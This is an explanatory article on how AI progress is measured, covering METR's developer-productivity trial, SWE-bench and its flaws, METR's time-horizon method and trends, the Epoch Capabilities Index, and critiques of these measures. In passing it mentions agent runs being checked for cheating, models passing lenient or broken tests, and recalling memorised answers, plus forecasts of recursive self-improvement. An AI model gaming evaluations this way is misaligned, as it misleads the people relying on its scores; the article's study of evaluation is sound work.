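# Measuring AI progress in practical assistance and in autonomous task completion

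## Two things to measure: help for a person and work done alone

Researchers track the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways, both of which involve giving systems work to do and recording the results. Studies of practical assistance leave a person in charge of the task and measure uplift, which is how much faster or better that person works with AI than without it. Studies of autonomous completion give the whole task to an AI system and record whether the result is right. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) distinguishes the two by who controls the process. It also points out that autonomy comes in degrees, since a system can work alone while a person watches and can step in. Most of the tests it surveys, however, measure either assistance or full autonomy.

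Most measurements of both kinds come from software engineering, largely because a computer can check much of the work by running the code.

### One bug, fixed twice

The code that checks new usernames in Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted names that ended with a line break. Its pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final line break. The fix was to replace `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. Anyone who knows where to look can do this in a minute, but it is harder to find the right place and be sure that nothing else relied on the old behaviour.

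Suppose that a developer who has worked on Django for years does the job with an AI assistant open beside the code. The task ends when the project accepts the change. The bug report leaves out much of what matters, such as how the tests should be written and whether existing sites will break, but the developer knows these things or knows whom to ask, and tells the assistant as much as seems worth typing. A colleague reviews the result. When the assistant proposes something wrong, the developer spends minutes reading, doubting and repairing it. If nobody notices the mistake, it affects the software's users later.

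*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured assistance in this setting. The study comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Sixteen developers brought 246 real jobs from projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For nearly every job, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. One job involved a language tool that counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected it to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it, was assigned to work without AI, and finished in 24 minutes. The trial's score is the percentage change in completion time, including rework after review, when AI is allowed.

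The username bug can also be given to an agent, a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can open a file, change it, run the program, look at the result and try again. The bug is one of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) assembled 2,294 such tasks from the history of 12 Python projects. With nobody to ask, the system works from the text of the bug report (195 words on average) and a copy of the code from before the repair (3,010 files and 438,000 lines on average).

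Each repair is graded with tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check the outcome. For this bug, a test might submit a username with a line break at the end and check that Django refuses it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes with some tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and others that pass both before and after, to catch a repair that breaks something else. The agent never sees either set. Its repair must pass all of them, and the score is the percentage of tasks on which it does. A failure lowers that percentage slightly but doesn't waste anyone's time.

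A percentage means little outside its own set of tasks, so METR uses a different unit for work done alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each system a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours.

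| | Trial by Becker and colleagues | SWE-bench | METR's time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A current issue in the developer's own project, up to an accepted change | A past issue, up to a change in the code | A self-contained job with clear criteria for success |
| Missing context | The developer supplies it | Nobody supplies it | Nobody supplies it, and the tasks need little |
| Judge | Usually another developer | Hidden tests | Automatic scoring |
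| Unit | Change in completion time, in percent | Share of tasks solved | Minutes or hours of skilled human work |
| Human comparison | The same developers without AI | None in the score | Professionals new to the task |
| Cost of a failure | Time to notice and repair it, which counts in the result | One task off the score | A failed run |

The row on human comparison covers two very different groups of people. A human baseline is the time or score of people on the same tasks, so it depends heavily on who those people are. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt its tasks, but they start each task without prior context, and METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer. Becker and colleagues compare the AI-assisted developer with someone who already knows the project very well. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may take that person only twenty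 minutes, so an agent that completes it would save them only twenty minutes.

### What can go wrong with a score

On benchmarks of this kind, a model always runs inside a harness (METR calls it a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays the same. The early SWE-bench results hinted at how much the set-up matters. Claude 2, then the best model tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human repair had changed. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Without that notice, someone reading a chart of the scores could mistake a better harness for a better model.

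Benchmarks can also saturate, which means that scores cluster near the maximum and no longer separate stronger systems from weaker ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, an exam on subjects from law to astronomy. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models cannot legitimately score much higher. Flat scores at that level are not evidence that models have stopped improving. Time horizons saturate in another way. Once a model solves the hardest tasks in the set, the tasks can no longer show its upper limit, and the margin of error becomes very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, it ran from 5 to 66 hours.

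Contamination means that the test items, or their answers, were in the model's training data. When OpenAI's researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identification number of the username bug task, the model reproduced the bug report and the repair, including the new pattern and the line numbers. All the frontier models in that check could reproduce such details for at least some tasks. A model may therefore pass the username bug task because it can find faults or because it remembers the answer, and the score does not show which.

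Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for OpenAI, includes a task about a bug in the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covers only that bug, a missing root of an equation, but the hidden tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed in the same change. Models often fixed the described bug and still failed, so failing this task is poor evidence that a model lacks the skill to fix that bug. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

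Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, only about 70% are sound, so the 80.3% score must include passes on broken tasks. Some of the tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes, which is one way a model can pass a broken task.

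Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts results outside the test. The METR trial is the standard cautionary example. By early 2025 models were scoring impressively on coding benchmarks, and machine-learning experts forecast that access to AI would cut the developers' completion time by 38%. Economists forecast 39%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards still believed that it had saved them 20%. The trial shows that models can score high on benchmarks and still slow developers down, but sixteen people using the tools of early 2025 are a narrow base for any general claim. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, has not widened that base much. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the researchers warned of selection effects and called their evidence on newly recruited developers "very weak".

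### Why the two measures can move apart

An agent that fails on half the bugs it gets may still be useful to a developer, depending on how much trouble the failures cause. If a bad repair is obvious at once, say because the program crashes, the developer can hand over every bug, discard the bad repairs and benefit from the rest. Even a failed attempt may have located the right file.

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, ran an experiment close to this case. They had 20 students work with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions while the programmer does the driving, and with OpenHands, an agent. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that existing agents had not solved alone. With the agent, the students' results were nonetheless 35% more often correct on average, and they spent about half as much of their own time. An agent with nothing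 to show on those tasks by itself was a real help to a person. (The study was small, with 40 minutes for each tool, and it compared the agent with a lesser assistant, so it gives no figure for uplift over working unaided.)

If an agent fixes nine bugs in ten correctly, the developer still has to read every change, because they don't know which fix is wrong and a subtly wrong username check looks much like a correct one. A developer who already knows that `$` should be `\Z` can type the fix in seconds. Explaining the problem to the agent, waiting for it and reading its change all take longer. In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025), the trial's first author, conjectures that suggestions might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers accept them without much checking, though the trial did not measure this. He adds that using an agent for one task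 can also make later work harder. If the agent does the first half of a job and the second half depends on knowing how the first was done, the developer has to reconstruct that knowledge, and may do better to write both halves.

Higher scores do reduce the checking problem, though perhaps more slowly than one would expect. METR (2026), a note by a main author of the time-horizon work, warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of automation. People may need to step in half as often, but the agent's failures will probably be more complicated and take more work to fix. The note also says that some tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to detect require a success rate of 98% or higher.

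Two systems with the same score can also differ in how well they work with a person. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 101 command-line tasks in two versions, one with full instructions from the start and one with a scripted user who released information bit by bit, changed requirements and gave or withheld permission. Overall pass rates were nearly the same in both versions. But models that finished equally many tasks differed sharply in how well they took correction or acknowledged risks, which a person working with them would soon notice. The scripted user is a poor substitute for such a person, since it never gets tired, distracted or impatient.

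Researchers disagree about what to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete alone, and reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argue that measures of this kind overstate how useful AI is, because real work is far messier than the tasks tested. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping tests of AI alone for quick screening and measuring the person and the AI as a team.

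## The case that progress is fast: time horizons on autonomous tasks

In the spring of 2023, the best language model could do programming jobs that take a skilled person three or four minutes. METR estimates that the best model of February 2026 could do jobs that take about twelve hours. Few benchmarks can compare these two models, because either the older one would score zero or the newer one would get full marks. A scale based on human working time can cover both, and stronger models too, since someone can always write a longer task. The estimates have also stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so readers may be tempted to extend it to predict when models will manage tasks of a month or a year.

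Naam notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on METR's idea of task length in both its scenario *AI 2027* and its later forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now thinks that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", meaning a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tracks what AI can do alone in another way, by following its own progress on an index of benchmark scores. At METR, one of the time-horizon work's main authors stands by the core results but writes in a note for the organization that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

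### How METR arrives at a time horizon

The tasks come from three collections. SWAA contains small computer jobs, HCAST contains harder problems in software engineering and related fields, and RE-Bench contains research-engineering problems in machine learning. METR (2026) counts 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), the January 2026 version, up from 170 in the first version (TH1). Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more.

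Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR has in mind something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

The professionals who provide the human baseline work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took to check the task. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, so most of those task lengths come from these substitutes.

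METR tries each model on a small practice set, picks a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The resulting agent then makes six independent attempts at every task in a separate test set, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the number of attempts as about eight per task.) Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR computes a result.

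By this point there is a long list of successes and failures for each model, with most of the successes on short tasks and most of the failures on long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to the list. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success on a task of any length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. When the task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and the formula gives a one-half chance of success. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by exp(β). The average β in the original study was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*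 (2025), so that factor is about 1.8.

Suppose an invented agent has a horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.6. At 80% success, the odds are four to one, so β times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Halving 240 minutes 2.31 times gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes.

The success rate changes slowly with task length. The invented agent would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. That helps to explain why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take a great many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

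The gap can be wider for real models. On the first version of the suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio between them is almost eleven, which implies a β of about 0.4, whereas the ratio in the invented example was five. Older models already had 80% horizons of about 27 minutes. The record 50% horizon therefore came mainly from better results on long tasks, and someone who needed a fairly dependable agent would have seen little change.

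An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help METR less than additional tasks would, because after an agent has failed a task three times, a fourth failure adds little information.

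The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitting a flexible curve (a spline) to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI across the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

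### From horizons to a doubling time

METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one about every 113 days. The full fit uses the eleven models in TH1.1 that were state of the art when they were released.

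| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

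METR calculates the intervals with a bootstrap, in which it redraws its tasks and runs at random many times, repeats the fit each time, and records how much the estimate varies. The intervals were wider with the old set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times with the new set, largely because it had twice as many long tasks.

The last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from following chance features of the data too closely. The correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee reported in April, includes the correction, but the other rows give January values, which do not. The correction would lower the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to no less than 256,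 which is still far inside the interval. The general picture stays the same, but comparing a January figure with a later one will misstate the change between them.

Estimates of the doubling time differ, mostly because they cover different periods and tasks. The first two columns of the next table give the period and tasks for each estimate, and the last column gives the equivalent growth over a year.

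| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row shows the doubling time of about seven months that made the chart famous. METR did not run the pre-2023 models on the new tasks, but when it combined the old estimates for those models with the new estimates for later ones, the doubling time was again 196 days. The shorter doubling times cover only recent years. On both sets of tasks, growth has been faster since 2024 than since 2023, which is the main evidence of acceleration in METR's series.

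The change of tasks accounts for a good part of the most striking figures. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models did not change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. METR also changed its testing software at the same time, but this mattered less. Two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old software, but when METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, each model's horizon was nearly the same under both.

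Fithian's finding is another reason to be cautious about the 89-day doubling time. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and o1, released that December, reached about 40 minutes in Lee's figures. Most of that increase fell in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The later increase from 60 to 320 minutes was outside that range, and the two models at its ends imply a doubling time of 113 days. This is still much faster than the long-run 196 days, so the easier range cannot explain all of the acceleration. However, two models are weak evidence for a rate, and the intervals around their horizons are wide.

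The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain, to test how far errors in them could distort the trend. If METR's times were all off by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies all the horizons by that factor, so it doesn't change the slope of the trend line.

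An error can change the slope of the trend only if it differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had its strongest people do its hardest tasks. The public data can't confirm or rule this out. If it happened, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR measured, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

Random errors in the human times also distort the horizons. They put a few hard tasks among the easy ones and a few easy tasks among the hard ones, which makes the fitted curve too flat. A flatter curve falls below 80% at a shorter task length and, for a model that still passes most of the longest tasks, reaches 50% at a longer one. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out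 any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction might raise the 80% horizons by about 20%.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a study from outside METR, also supports the exponential trend. It estimates how difficult each task is from which models solve it. This difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need, so a model's results on a new benchmark can be converted into human working time even if nobody has timed a person on it. With this method, the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, which agrees with METR's long-run trend but is slower than METR's figures for recent years.

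METR's July 2025 study of other domains found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed widely in length. It excluded benchmarks where the time a task takes humans poorly predicts its difficulty for AI. The study measured this relationship with β, which is how steeply AI success falls as tasks take humans longer, and excluded a benchmark if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. For benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage, it had to assume a β of about 0.6, because one number isn't enough to estimate both β and the horizon. The similar trends across domains support the method, but the exclusions limit the main analysis to domains where it works tolerably well.

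For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the growth in time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows ever faster and reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve that flattens out, but because the data show no sign of a slowdown, small changes in the estimates lead to very different ceilings. This supports using the exponential for now, but doesn't settle whether growth will level off.

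### Past sixteen hours, and the update of November 2026

Any set of tasks has a longest task, although working time has no upper limit. As a simplified example, if all 31 of the long tasks in TH1.1 took a person exactly eight hours and β were 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve about 20 of them, one with a 32-hour horizon about 24, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 27. A fourfold difference in horizon changes the expected score by only about seven tasks, and luck or a few faulty tasks could account for much of that. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide.

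In its February 2026 progress report, METR called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated" and wrote that stronger systems would require longer tasks. METR (2026) had published TH1.1 only weeks before. On 8 May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The most-watched series in the field could then no longer show how fast the best models were improving.

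The successor, TH2, appeared on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The post covers public models and abilities that matter for AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. (Models were weaker where the work called for judgment.)

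Those times are hard to estimate. METR's usual procedure needs several successful attempts by skilled people. For a task that takes one working week, five attempts would take five weeks of expert labour, and some of the people would probably fail or give up. In TH1.1, METR filled the gaps with experts' estimates and testers' times. For TH2, Kinniment and colleagues discuss difficulty estimation and human baselining in the same appendix, which suggests that the suite again combines measured and estimated lengths.

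*BRIDGE* offers another way to estimate the length of a task that nobody has timed. It infers the task's difficulty from which models can solve it, then converts that difficulty into hours. The method is inexpensive, but the conversion is learned from tasks that people have completed. It is not known whether it holds for tasks several times longer, and Fithian's flat stretch shows that the relation between difficulty and hours can change along the scale. Expert estimates have a different weakness, because people are often wrong about how long a big job will take. With either method, the hours assigned to the longest tasks are less reliable than those assigned to the shortest.

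The headline results are a time horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes both figures from The Information, a news outlet, and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can now finish week-long tasks. The figures are third-hand and rounded. Even without statistical uncertainty, "about a work week" might mean anything from 30 to 50 hours, and the true interval is unlikely to be narrow because the task lengths are estimated. Using the figure to rank GPT-6 Astra against its rivals would be unwise.

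This fits the earlier series reasonably well. Horizons rose from 12 hours in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, to 40 hours in September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. That is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, though the two horizons come from different task suites, so the match may be partly luck. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is close to the 109 days that the oldest suite gave for the period since 2024 and longer than the 89 days from TH1.1. On this evidence, horizons kept growing about tenfold a year through 2026, which is very fast by the standards of 2019 to 2023 but not a further acceleration.

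### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a check that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. It combines the results of many models on many benchmarks into one score per model. The mathematics resembles that of METR's curve. Each model has an unknown ability, each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and steepness, and the expected score is a logistic function of the gap between ability and difficulty. Epoch AI fits these values jointly to all the known results.

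A model doesn't have to take every benchmark for this to work. If a model from 2023 and one from 2026 share no test, models from the years between can connect them, because they took some of the older tests and some of the newer ones. Harder benchmarks can therefore replace easy ones as those saturate. But the units have no meaning in themselves. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A manager can't work out what GPT-5 can do from an ECI of 150, whereas a time horizon of three hours at least appears to show this.

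A time horizon that doubles at a constant rate should correspond to a constant yearly gain in ECI points, provided that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, as *BRIDGE* found. A straight line on the ECI therefore supports an exponential trend in METR's data, and a line that bends upwards would mean that the doubling time is shrinking.

For public models, the ECI has risen almost linearly. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's research. That rate is about a sixth higher, but it is weak evidence of a speed-up because the two figures cover different periods and different versions of the index.

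Anthropic's data suggest a much larger speedup. METR researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models, and published a report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also gives METR's overall judgment that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

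The estimated speed-up depends heavily on which models one counts. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that the company has not released. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone, one can make a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Including internal models is reasonable, because they show a company's progress earlier than its products do. But if the older part of the series contains only released models and the newest part includes unreleased ones, that difference could also bend the line upwards.

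METR itself cautions that the index covers work that is easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that the data were proprietary and could help competitors.

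The ECI and the time horizons therefore both show that performance on well-defined tasks has grown quickly and steadily since 2024, but together they don't establish how the pace changed over the last year. If the pace of public models had doubled since late 2025, the time horizon should by now be doubling about every two months, but the November update reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. The doubling of pace at Anthropic may be real but not yet visible in public models, or it may turn out to be smaller when other people can examine the data.

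Naam, a critic, describes influential forecasts as implying that AI will do tasks worth years of human work by next year. A steady doubling every 3.6 months would be too slow for that. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, reaching a task of one working year (about 2,000 hours) would require 5.6 doublings and take until spring 2028. At the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would take until autumn 2029. If the pace doubled and stayed doubled, it would take until summer 2027. To reach tasks of several years by then, the pace would have to keep increasing, as the AI Futures Project expects it to when AI takes over more of the research.

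METR saw no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this conclusion. Even people who accept most of the argument disagree about when AI will fully automate AI research. Thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat below one half, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. The post also warns that with exponential growth, small changes in the acceleration can move such dates a long way.

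## The case that time horizons mislead, and the replies

A time-horizon chart can misstate AI models' time horizons or how fast those horizons are growing. Even when both are accurate, the chart can mislead readers who take a twelve-hour horizon to mean that an AI can do a person's job for a day and a half. Critics have raised all three problems, often in the same essay, and METR concedes more of them than readers of its chart usually notice.

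### Tasks that are tidier than work

Witkin starts from five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real work, which METR's own researchers published. A program scores every task, so the designers must fix the form of the answer in advance and leave little room for value judgments. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents, and it seldom has to conserve limited resources. Few single mistakes have serious consequences. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. None of this holds for a developer who repairs Django's username check. Colleagues keep editing the code, a reviewer may want a different solution, and a careless change can lock people out of their accounts.

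METR's researchers broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored tasks on them. No model in the original study had a success rate above 30% on the messiest half. Witkin argues that this result should have been the headline because it is the closest to real software work. He could have made a stronger case, because even the messiest half is fairly tidy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scores above 8. A job that combined twelve of the factors would be messier than any task in the suite.

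But the 30% figure describes models from early 2025 or earlier, when the best horizon was about an hour. It would matter for the trend only if models were improving more slowly on messy tasks than on tidy ones. METR's researchers found similar but noisier trends when they repeated their analysis on various subsets of the tasks.

Still, METR gave a reason to expect the gap to grow in its January 2026 note on limitations. AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that a program can score, and any task METR can score automatically could be used for such training. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own training material, which it acknowledges is hard.

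METR's November 2026 update tested judgment more directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Witkin's view of the models' level of ability, at a time when the best horizon on the main suite had reached about a working week. It is harder to say how far short the models fell, because many human newcomers would also struggle to design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use.

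Defenders of the chart often point out that horizons grow exponentially in other fields too. Witkin, replying to readers on Transformer, which published his essay, denies that this is independent support. He argues that annotators guessed many of the human times in those other benchmarks, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies tune their models aggressively for all of them. These common faults could produce similar growth rates. The horizons differ greatly in length, though. METR estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer work, such as finding and clicking the right button, than for software tasks.

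In some fields, human time is also a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, compared people's predictions of difficulty with agents' results. Of the tasks people expected to be hard, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those expected to be easy. METR mentions another case from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid programming jobs. A job's price should reflect the engineering hours it takes, but price did not correlate with a model's success, and the METR author does not know why.

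The method did better in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied it to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found it useful and robust as a description. The paper also warned that the horizons depend on the task family and on whose times serve as the baseline. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) points out that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI, while others take people very long and AI almost no time, so human time cannot explain every improvement. He still thinks that such a clear trend across very different tasks suggests that METR is measuring something real.

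### The people behind the hours

Witkin considers the human completion times a more serious problem than the tasks. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original study, it used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin objects that nobody can infer from three people in one social network how long software engineers in general would take. He adds that METR paid by the hour, so slower people earned more.

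Bonuses made the pay scheme less perverse than it sounds. Anyone who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the fastest person also received the full rate multiplied by that average. Suppose the rate is $80 and the average time is two hours. Someone who finishes first, in one hour, earns $80 in wages and $240 in bonuses. Someone who succeeds in three hours earns $240 in wages and an $80 bonus. Both receive $320, but the first has two more hours to earn money, so working slowly pays only for someone unlikely to be the fastest.

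Other features of the baselines matter more, and they do not all affect the recorded times in the same direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges that its testers had much less context than ordinary employees, which may lengthen the recorded times. In *General capability*, an essay on whether AI capability has a proper scale, Lewis (2026) recalls a METR comparison in which METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers at tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. At that ratio, a task recorded as twelve hours might take an insider little more than an hour.

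*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that counting only successful attempts has the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter. If someone gives up after six hours, those hours never enter the average, although they are evidence that the task is long. METR left out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It also used the geometric mean, which gives shorter times than the arithmetic mean, which would be about 25% higher. These errors partly cancel, but nobody knows the net error. A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer twelve hours when they succeed, and the number would be different for anyone else.

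METR mainly replies that the slope matters more than the level, and that an error common to all tasks does not change the slope. It thinks even an error that grows with task length should have little effect, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks threefold relative to the shortest, only 1.6 of those doublings would be spurious, and the long-run doubling time would be about 12% too short.

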